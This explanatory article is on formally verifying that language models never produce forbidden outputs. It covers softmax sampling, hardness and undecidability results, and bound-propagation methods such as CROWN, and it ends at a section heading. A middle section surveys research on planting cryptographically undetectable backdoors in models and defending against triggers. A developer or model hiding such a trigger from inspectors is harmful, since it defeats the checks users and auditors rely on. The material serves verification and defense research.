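# Can we ever prove that a language model will never say something?

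## What it means for a language model never to say something

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a user's prompt, it returns a response, which may be a paragraph, a piece of code or a command to another program. Companies that deploy these models want some responses never to appear, such as a customer's private data or directions for building a weapon. They mostly test for this by having people send prompts and read the responses. In formal verification, a branch of computer science much older than language models, researchers prove mathematically that a program behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. They have done this for programs as large as an operating-system kernel. Whether such a proof is possible for a language model depends on what "never" means, which depends on how the model produces its text.

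### From prompt to response

Models read and write tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary, or list of all tokens, is finite. Google's Gemma 4 E4B has 262,144 entries in its output layer, reserved ones included, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). At each step the network reads all the text so far and assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, the token's logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

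P(v) = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four tokens, each standing for a customer-service program's possible next action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at temperature 1. The probability of a denial falls to 0.001 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 0.079 at temperature 2.

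The program then picks a token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so the toy program looks up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 the same program denies the request about one time in fifty. With either method, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

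Under greedy decoding, a prompt always gets the same response as long as the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training), the settings and the details of the computer arithmetic stay the same. But the arithmetic can change. For example, Hydari and Iqbal say that the way a shared server groups its requests can shift the probabilities slightly. Anyone proving something about greedy decoding therefore has to state which arithmetic they are assuming.

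Under sampling a prompt has a whole distribution of responses. The probability of any one of them is a product with one factor per token. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the last being the end marker,

Pₓ(y) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, proved that models built on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, always reach the end marker with probability 1. The probabilities of all finite responses to a prompt therefore add up to 1, and it makes sense to speak of the total probability of a set of them.

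### Why the literal claim fails under plain sampling

The exponential of any number is greater than zero. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that softmax therefore gives every token a positive probability after every prompt, and that changing the temperature does not change this. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too, and every finite string of tokens is a possible response to every prompt.

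A string that a model can produce may still be extremely unlikely. If each token of a 20-token string has probability 0.001 when its turn comes, the string has probability 10⁻⁶⁰, before counting the end marker. A service that had produced a trillion responses a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10³⁰ responses. But unlikely strings are numerous and their probabilities add up, so the chance of producing a forbidden string depends as much on which set of strings is forbidden as on how improbable each one is. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens together have 3 percent of the probability at each step, and finds that a 500-token response is then almost certain to contain at least one.

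For some models, we can calculate a minimum probability for any response. Google's Gemma 2 caps its final logits between −30 and 30, according to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024). Two logits can therefore differ by at most 60, and with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least roughly e⁻⁶⁰ / 256,000, or 3 × 10⁻³², at temperature 1. Any given 20-token response then has a probability of at least about 10⁻⁶⁶¹ after any prompt. Further training can lower the probability of a bad response towards this minimum, but not to zero while the cap remains.

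The exceptions come from how systems implement and use the formula. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) warns that "every string is a possible output" is an assumption to justify for each system; a limit on response length already breaks it. Many services also use decoding rules that set the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero. Rounding can do the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax term becomes zero once its logit is about 103 below the highest one, according to the calculation in *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026). *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) puts the threshold near 92 for bf16, a common 16-bit format. Gemma 2's maximum gap of 60 is below both thresholds at temperature 1. In a model without a logit cap, rounding might make some strings unreachable, but relying on that would require proving that the gap is large enough after every relevant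 prompt.

Greedy decoding is different because each prompt yields a single response, and a given string may well be the response to no prompt. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that for almost all settings of its weights, a transformer can produce any output if an attacker may feed it arbitrary vectors in place of tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab also found input vectors that made GPT-2, a 2019 model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. But a person typing a prompt can only combine tokens from a fixed list, and each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly cover that situation. So for greedy decoding and ordinary prompts, the claim that a model never writes a given string may be true, and it is worth trying to prove.

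### Four choices inside the word "never"

Someone who asks for a guarantee has to say which prompts it covers. A result about one prompt does not carry over to any other, even the same question with a comma removed. A result about all prompts needs a maximum prompt length, and even at 20 tokens, Gemma 4's vocabulary allows about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸ sequences. In a deployed product, the prompt also includes text the user never sees, such as the operator's standing instructions and any documents the system has fetched, so a guarantee about all prompts has to cover that text too.

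The guarantee must also specify what it forbids, and an exact string is far easier to handle than a meaning. Even an exact string can be spelled in many ways as tokens, because a model can assemble a word from smaller pieces. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that "Hello, world" has hundreds of such spellings. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all of them, so a proof that rules out only the usual token sequence does not rule out the others. Meanings are harder to forbid because the same information can appear in different strings. A proof that a model never prints a certain password does not stop it from printing the password backwards, or with a space after each letter. Amer and colleagues distinguish rules by what a program can check. A simple automaton can find any of a list of banned phrases in a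 single pass through the text, but no algorithm gives the right verdict on every string when the rule forbids false statements of arithmetic, or code that does harm when run.

Verifiers get around this by replacing the meaning with an oracle, a fixed, computable test that labels each response acceptable or forbidden. The test may be a word list, a program that scans code for security holes, or a second neural network trained to recognize harmful text. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a method for bounding such probabilities, requires only that the oracle always give the same response the same label. Any resulting guarantee therefore applies only to the oracle's labels. If the oracle labels a poison recipe written in verse as acceptable, the model could still produce it even though the proof is correct.

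A guarantee can describe the model alone or the whole system around it. A filter that searches every outgoing response for a phrase and withholds any match ensures that the system never outputs the phrase, whatever the model generates, as long as the filter works and nothing bypasses it. This guarantee is easy to provide, but it doesn't hold for a model whose weights anyone can download, because, as Wadhwa and colleagues note, an attacker can simply remove the filter. A system can also satisfy almost any prohibition by answering every prompt with the same refusal, so a system-level guarantee is of little use without some account of how many good responses the system still lets through.

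The last choice is between requiring zero probability and allowing a small one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, observe that the chance of a harmful response is rarely exactly zero, even after careful safety training. With plain softmax it is never zero, because every token gets a positive probability. Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone writing a rule about meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the kind of attacker it assumes. How low the rate should be depends on volume. A service that gives a billion responses a day could stay within a limit of one in a million and still produce a thousand forbidden responses daily. An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a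 million attempts is about 63 percent.

Let X be the set of prompts that the guarantee covers and B the set of responses that the oracle labels forbidden. Together, X and B form the specification. For a prompt x, let g(x) be the model's greedy response, Pₓ(B) the total probability that the model samples a forbidden response, and Qₓ(B) the probability that the whole system, including its filters, delivers one. The highest tolerated probability of a forbidden response is ε (epsilon).

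| Claim in words | In symbols | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding gives no forbidden response to one prompt | g(x) ∉ B | One run of the model |
| Greedy decoding gives no forbidden response to any covered prompt | g(x) ∉ B for every x in X | A proof covering all of X, or one prompt that fails |
| Sampling gives forbidden responses zero probability on every covered prompt | Pₓ(B) = 0 for every x in X | False under plain softmax if B contains any finite response |
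| Forbidden responses to one prompt stay within the limit | Pₓ(B) ≤ ε | A bound on the total probability of B after that prompt |
| Forbidden responses stay within the limit on every covered prompt | Pₓ(B) ≤ ε for every x in X | A bound that holds for all of X at once |
| The system as a whole stays within the limit on every covered prompt | Qₓ(B) ≤ ε for every x in X | A bound that takes the filter into account |

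People often mistake a weaker claim for the one about every prompt. The weaker claim is that the average of Pₓ(B) over some collection of typical prompts is at most ε. That average can be tiny even if one rare prompt produces the forbidden response every time, and an attacker who finds that prompt will keep using it.

### Existence and absence

One example is enough to prove that an output can occur. If someone finds a prompt whose greedy response is forbidden, anyone with the same model and settings can confirm it by running the prompt. This disproves the claim that the output never occurs, without any theory of how the network works. Under sampling, a single forbidden response shows less, because its probability was already positive. To disprove a claim that the probability of a forbidden response stays within some limit, one must find a prompt for which it exceeds that limit.

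Showing that a model will never say something is harder, because the argument has to cover every prompt in the specification, including those nobody has thought of. Tests cannot do this. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, repeated sampling from one model on one prompt produced no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Softmax guarantees that those four responses also had a positive probability at 0.7, but testing only at that setting would have missed them. Failing to find a prompt that produces the output, even after a long search, also does not show that no such prompt exists. As Jiang and Haghtalab stress about their own theorem, an input that produces a given output can exist even when there is no feasible way to find it.

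A proof of absence therefore has to cover many inputs at a time by reasoning about the network's calculations. A proof method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "don't know" is sound. For greedy decoding and a finite set of prompts, running the model on each prompt in turn is both sound and complete, but with 10¹⁰⁸ prompts it could not finish in any practical amount of time. Faster complete methods exist, but in the worst case they also take too long to be practical.

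Researchers use three main methods. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network can take on a set of inputs. It proves the property if no value in the final range would produce a forbidden output. Branch and bound splits the inputs or the network's internal states into cases, and keeps splitting until the bounds prove the property in every case or it finds a counterexample. Falsification searches for a counterexample without trying to prove that none exists.

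## Why the question is hard in the worst case

All three methods work on the same decision problem, or yes-or-no question: given a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of outputs, does any allowed input produce one of those outputs? When the set contains the forbidden outputs, "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and "no" guarantees that no allowed input produces a forbidden output. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Its results here are about the worst case, meaning the time and memory a method would need to answer correctly for every network, including networks designed to be difficult.

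### A logic puzzle written as a network

The oldest of these results is about ReLU networks, which are much simpler than language models. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the decision problem for these networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if anyone who has the right example can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the example is an input, and confirming it takes one run of the network. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

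The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate that clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If a and b are 0 and c is 1, the inner sum is 0 and so is y. Every other choice makes the sum at least 1, so y is 1. The last layer adds the values of the clauses. With n clauses, the network outputs n exactly when all of them are true, so a fast way to tell whether the network can output n would also solve the puzzle.

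A network also accepts fractions as inputs, which leaves a gap in the argument. If a, b and c are all 0.5, the inner sum is 1.5 and the clause counts as true. Setting every variable to 0.5 therefore makes every clause of every puzzle count as true, so the network needs an extra part that rejects fractions. The original proof includes such a part, but it accepts 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in this step and repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

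Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the same idea to build SAT ReLU, a set of test problems for programs that verify networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The set has 100 random puzzles, half of them solvable, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Each puzzle becomes a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output shows whether the clauses are all true, and the second is positive if any input is a fraction. One expression that detects fractions is max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Manino knew the right answer to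 each puzzle in advance, so a verifier that gives the wrong one must contain a bug.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They proved separately that it stays hard when the weights can only be zero, one negative value or one positive value. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method, settles the question for that pattern in polynomial time. We can answer "yes" as soon as we find one pattern that works, but to answer "no" we have to rule out every pattern, and n units can have up to 2ⁿ of them. The aircraft-control networks that Katz and colleagues tested have 300 units each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

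### Transformers that read text of any length

A ReLU network takes a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer uses attention to read a sequence of varying length. At each position in the text, an attention layer scores every position it can access, then computes a weighted average of the information stored there. Deployed models get the weights from softmax, so every position gets some weight. Theorists often substitute hardmax, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or splits it equally among ties. They also tend to study transformers that accept or reject a string instead of continuing it. Here, "accept" can mean that the next greedy token is the forbidden one.

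*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which are transformers that read a whole string and then accept or reject it. The paper considers idealized encoders that use hardmax, read strings of any length and calculate without rounding. It proves that whether such an encoder accepts at least one string is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every such encoder, however long it runs.

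Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange's proof uses a tiling puzzle. The player has a finite set of tile types, rules for which types may sit side by side or one above the other, and a required first and last tile. The goal is to fill a triangle of any size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. No algorithm can tell for every set of rules whether this is possible, because the rows can record the successive steps of a computer program, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish. The proof writes the triangle as a string, row by row, and constructs a four-layer encoder that checks it. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the string. The third uses attention to look up the neighboring tiles and check the rules, and the fourth combines the results. The encoder accepts a string exactly when it describes a correct tiling,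 so an algorithm that could always tell whether such an encoder accepts any string could also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

This encoder differs from a deployed model in several ways, and its builders single out its use of hardmax, since they could not say whether the result also holds for softmax. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it does. Their transformers need only two softmax layers and no information about word order. They count how often each token appears and can test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. Whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers is Hilbert's tenth problem, which mathematicians proved undecidable in 1970. The remaining differences from deployed models are the unlimited length of the text and the unlimited precision of the arithmetic.

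Limiting the precision makes the question decidable. If the encoder uses a fixed number of bits for each value, it can distinguish only so many situations, and a very long string must contain stretches that don't affect whether the encoder accepts it. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that these stretches can be cut out. If the encoder accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, so a search can stop at that length. Their argument covers both softmax and hardmax, and position codes that repeat after a certain distance, as many do in practice. It places the problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a "yes" can be confirmed in exponential time, given the right example. If the position codes may be arbitrary, the problem is also NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in that class. It is proven that no polynomial-time method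 can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, whereas the corresponding claim about NP-complete problems is only believed.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger result for a simpler kind of transformer. These transformers use unique hard attention, in which each position copies information from exactly one other position, choosing the leftmost or rightmost if there is a tie. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it takes memory exponential in the transformer's size.

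Their proof also uses tilings, but the grid is 2ᴺ columns wide and as tall as needed. The string lists the tiles in order, each with its column number written in N binary digits. To check a tile, the transformer looks back to the previous tile and confirms that the column number has gone up by one. It then looks back to the most recent tile with the same column number, which is the neighbor in the row before. A small transformer can therefore check a huge grid. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to build transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. Someone who tested such a transformer on every string that could ever be stored would see it reject them all and might wrongly conclude that it accepts nothing.

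Such strings would not fit into any real model. Unique hard attention is also more powerful than softmax at fixed precision, so the hardness may not carry over to deployed models. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the softmax version of their comparison to future work.

### A finite list of prompts

A deployed model has a maximum prompt length and fixed arithmetic, so under greedy decoding one could in principle settle the question by testing each of the finitely many prompts. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, which is only a page or two of text, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length prompts. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 10¹¹⁰.

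Enumeration works when the specification covers few prompts. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted secrets in models and then ran every prompt that a small grammar could generate, 4,096 for each secret. They could then be certain whether a model revealed its secret to any of those prompts under greedy decoding. Even so, one of their 48 verdicts changed when they ran the prompts in batches instead of one at a time, because batching can alter the arithmetic slightly.

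Feng and Stiller analyzed whether a cleverer method could avoid going through the whole list when prompts and responses have limited length. Their analysis covers any model and any leak test that run in polynomial time, but not leaks that no such test can recognize. Deciding whether some prompt causes a leak under greedy decoding is NP-complete, because a model can be a program that prints the secret only if the prompt solves a given logic puzzle. Certifying that no prompt causes a leak is the opposite problem, so it is complete for co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

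This affects auditors as well as developers. A company that spends years establishing that its model never leaks may still have no short proof for others to check. Unless NP and co-NP are the same class, which most researchers doubt, no single efficient and sound method of checking proofs allows a short proof for every model that never leaks. When a model does leak, the prompt that causes the leak is always a short proof.

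The difficulty can also come from the prompt rather than the model's weights. Feng and Stiller construct one fixed transformer for which certification is co-NP-complete. The puzzle is in the first part of the prompt, which resembles the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot. For example, an operator could tell a capable model to reveal a password only to users who solve a certain puzzle. Whether any user can get the password then depends on whether the puzzle has a solution.

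Sampling makes the problem harder. Even for one prompt, finding out whether the probability of a leak is above some limit can require adding up the probabilities of exponentially many possible random choices, and a certificate has to cover every prompt. Feng and Stiller show that for any fixed limit strictly between 0 and 1, the exact problem is complete for co-NP^PP, a class that combines both difficulties. The extra difficulty disappears if the only random step is a single draw at the end from a table of probabilities that the program has already computed. But a language model's response usually takes many draws, each of which affects the next.

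### What the hardness results leave open

These theorems are about whole families of networks. They imply that every general method will be slow or fail on some networks in the family, but they don't identify which ones, and a particular trained model may be easy. Suppose a model's output layer treats two tokens identically, except that it always subtracts 1 from the logit of the second. Greedy decoding will then never pick the second token, whatever the prompt, because the first always has a higher logit. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of their 300-unit networks, despite the huge number of possible on-off patterns, partly because many units turned out not to matter.

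A method can also give up completeness and still be sound. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that undecidability does not rule out methods that sometimes fail to reach an answer.

Another option is to build models that are easier to verify. Feng and Stiller found one design that can be certified in polynomial time. Its early layers attend only to a short stretch of neighboring tokens, and its last layer has a single attention head, one unit of attention with its own scores, that attends to the whole prompt. Feng and Stiller also assume a fixed vocabulary, exact arithmetic and a choice between two output tokens. But exact certification becomes co-NP-complete again if the last layer has a second head, or if two layers attend to the whole prompt, even with one head each. Current language models have dozens of layers with many heads, so they are far from meeting these conditions.

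We do not know whether ordinary training produces models that are hard to verify. In the hardest cases that Bergsträßer and colleagues built, the transformer works like an enormous counter. They say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions. However, a developer could deliberately make a model hard to verify.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client could hide a backdoor from every practical test. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or denied. The company keeps a secret key that lets it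 reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. The first covers a tester who can submit inputs to the model but cannot see its weights. If secure digital signatures exist, a company can put a backdoor into any classifier so that no efficient tester, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

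In the second result, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. For two particular training methods, no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from an honestly trained one. The proof for one method assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a densely connected group of points hidden in a random graph. Both methods produce neural networks with only one hidden layer.

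The second result limits what an efficient program can verify. If such a program soundly certifies that slight changes to an input never reverse a classifier's decision, it must refuse to certify the models with backdoors. Since it cannot distinguish them from honest models produced by the same training method, it must also refuse almost all of those honest models, including any that do resist slight changes.

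*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends these results to any training method and to language models, even if the tester sees the weights. It assumes that even an honest developer scrambles the finished model with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this is far too inefficient for practical use. They also point out that for one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can efficiently find inputs that work even better than the backdoor, which means the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

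Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in networks with many layers and does give such power. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses its input, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The key lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any such pair. If the first layer compresses strongly, even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell which models have the backdoor only slightly better than by guessing, because honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too, although no efficient method can find them.

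These theorems rule out any efficient inspection of the weights that could clear every model an untrusted developer might supply. They don't show that any deployed language model contains a backdoor. Most of them concern classifiers, and the attacker has to control the training.

A defender can examine each input as it arrives instead of inspecting the model in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger and behaves as before on almost all other inputs. The defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. An efficient defender can nearly always win for some classes of functions, including every class that an algorithm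 can efficiently learn from examples. But the paper proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense works in general for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include large neural networks.

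## Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

The hardness results don't rule out methods that are sound but incomplete, and bound propagation is the most common of these. The ranges it computes are usually wider than the true ones. If the final range contains a forbidden output, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how this works and how it fails:

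f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose f(x) is the logit of a forbidden token, and some permitted token always has a logit of 0.6. To show that the forbidden token never has the higher logit, we need to prove that f(x) never exceeds 0.6. This is true because f(x) is 0 until x reaches 0, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

### Intervals

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, records only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. Take a linear layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u. Its outputs lie between

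l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and W⁻ does the same for the negative ones. A positive weight contributes least when its input is smallest, and a negative weight contributes least when its input is largest. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's input, 2x − 1, lies between −3 and 1, so its output also lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second output from the first gives a range from −1 to 1. The upper bound of 1 is correct but too high to prove the claim. The difference could equal 1 only if the first unit output 1, which requires x = 1, and the second output 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it ignores the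 fact that both units take the same x as input.

The error grows with depth because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports this problem in a verifier split between two graphics processors. To reduce communication, the verifier used intervals for some of the ranges inside the network and a tighter method for the rest. With two layers of 256 units, the final bounds matched those of the tighter method alone almost exactly. With four layers they were off by up to about 6, and with six layers by almost 800.

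Intervals can grow without limit even when the true values stay close to zero. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a memory of two numbers, pictured as a point in the plane. Each step turns the point by 45 degrees, moves it about 15 percent closer to zero, and adds a small input of size at most ε. The point can never get further than about 4.7ε from zero. But intervals can describe only upright squares, so each time a square turns by 45 degrees, the bound has to be a larger upright square that contains it. After 100 steps, the interval bound is about 200 million times ε.

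### Lines in place of numbers

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. It bounds the unit's value from below and above with two linear functions of the input, rather than two numbers. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018).

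A linear layer needs no approximation. For a ReLU, CROWN first needs a range from l to u for the unit's input. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Both cases are already linear. If the range includes both signs, CROWN uses

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range.

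CROWN then works backward from the output. Wherever a unit has a positive coefficient, an upper bound on the output needs the unit's upper line, and wherever it has a negative coefficient, it needs the lower line. In the example, the first unit has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is (x + 1)/2. The second has the lower line α(2x − 1). Together they give

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1) = (1/2 − 2α)x + 1/2 + α

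The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at one end of the range. It equals 3α at x = −1 and 1 − α at x = 1. Choosing α = 1/4 makes the larger of these two values as small as possible, which gives a bound of 0.75.

No other choice of lines gives a tighter bound. At x = 0.5, any line that stays above the first ReLU over the whole range is at least 0.75, and any line that stays below the second is at most 0. The method therefore cannot prove that f ≤ 0.6 over the full range, even though the true maximum is 0.5. Splitting the range in two and bounding each part separately completes the proof, as the next section explains.

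The bound depends on α, and no fixed rule for choosing α is best for every network. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the ReLU and its lower line. For the second unit, l = −3 and u = 1, so this rule sets α to 0 and gives a bound of 1, no better than intervals. An older method, Fast-Lin, uses the slope of the upper line, which here is 1/4, the best value. On the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, their rule usually did better than Fast-Lin and certified distances up to 26 percent larger.

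Alpha-CROWN, the method from *Fast and Complete* (2020), optimizes all the units' α values together by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so stopping the search early can make the bound looser but not incorrect.

These calculations are faster than computing an exact answer. For m layers of n units each, CROWN's running time grows as m²n³, and in 2018 it could bound a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Memory is now a tighter limit than time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, the same as the number of entries in Gemma 4's output layer. Bounding it for a batch of 2,048 inputs took almost 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor.

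### Products, softmax and normalization

Transformers contain operations that a simple ReLU network does not. An attention layer computes scores by multiplying a vector from one position, the query, by vectors from the others, the keys, coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. It then uses the scores to average a third set of vectors, the values. The queries, keys and values all change with the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two varying quantities.

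Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first method for this. If x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y between l_y and u_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) and (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) are never negative. Multiplying them out gives two planes that enclose the product:

l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓu_y

If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the upper plane for their product is x − y + 1. It is exact at three corners of the square, but at x = 1 and y = −1 it gives 3 when the product is −1. A second plane, y − x + 1, is exact at that corner and equally far off at the opposite one. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) blends the two planes and searches for the best mixture, as alpha-CROWN searches for slopes. In this example, an even mixture gives a flat bound of 1, the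 product's true maximum.

Softmax is hard to bound because each weight depends on all the scores. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes how Bonaert and colleagues tightened the bounds in 2021 by using the fact that the weights always add up to 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) used curved bounds, and lines tangent to those curves, to certify more inputs of small attention networks than earlier straight-line bounds could.

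*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to bound the weighted average exactly when a verifier knows only a separate range for each score. For fixed values, the average is smallest when the positions with the smallest values get their highest possible scores and the rest get their lowest. Only the cutoff between the two groups is unknown, so with K positions there are K + 1 cases to try. In one test, small transformers distinguished images of a handwritten 0 from a 1, and each pixel could change by up to 0.03. When the model read each image as 16 tokens, CROWN certified 20 percent of the correctly classified images and the new method certified 78 percent. With all ten digits, the rates were 0.1 and 1.2 percent.

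The same method certified 18 percent of artificial test cases with 4 tokens, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32 or more. Some of the cases it could not certify withstood every attack that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tried. No sound method can get a better bound from the separate score ranges alone, so any improvement has to use the connections between scores, or between scores and values.

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying a single attention head. Finding the head's exact worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens if both may vary within boxes. If the query is fixed, it takes polynomial time even though the head still uses softmax, so the difficulty comes from the products. Ataei also proves that any method that bounds one operation at a time adds up worst cases that may not occur together. Intervals made the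 same kind of error in the two-unit example.

Ataei's alternative keeps the products and the values in a single optimization problem. Its error shrinks roughly with the square of the input region's size. On every head of the smallest version of GPT-2, it gave tighter bounds than CROWN and alpha-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, each result covers only one head, with small changes to its input vectors, so the results together don't prove anything about the text GPT-2 produces.

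The last difficulty is layer normalization, which rescales each position's vector by dividing by the standard deviation of its coordinates. If the range for the standard deviation extends close to zero, the range for the quotient becomes very wide. Shi and colleagues removed this division from the models they tested, as did Liu and colleagues in their main experiments. Removing it barely reduced accuracy in the 2020 models, but GPT-2 and most other language models include it, so the certificates apply to a simpler kind of network.

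### How large a model, and how large a region

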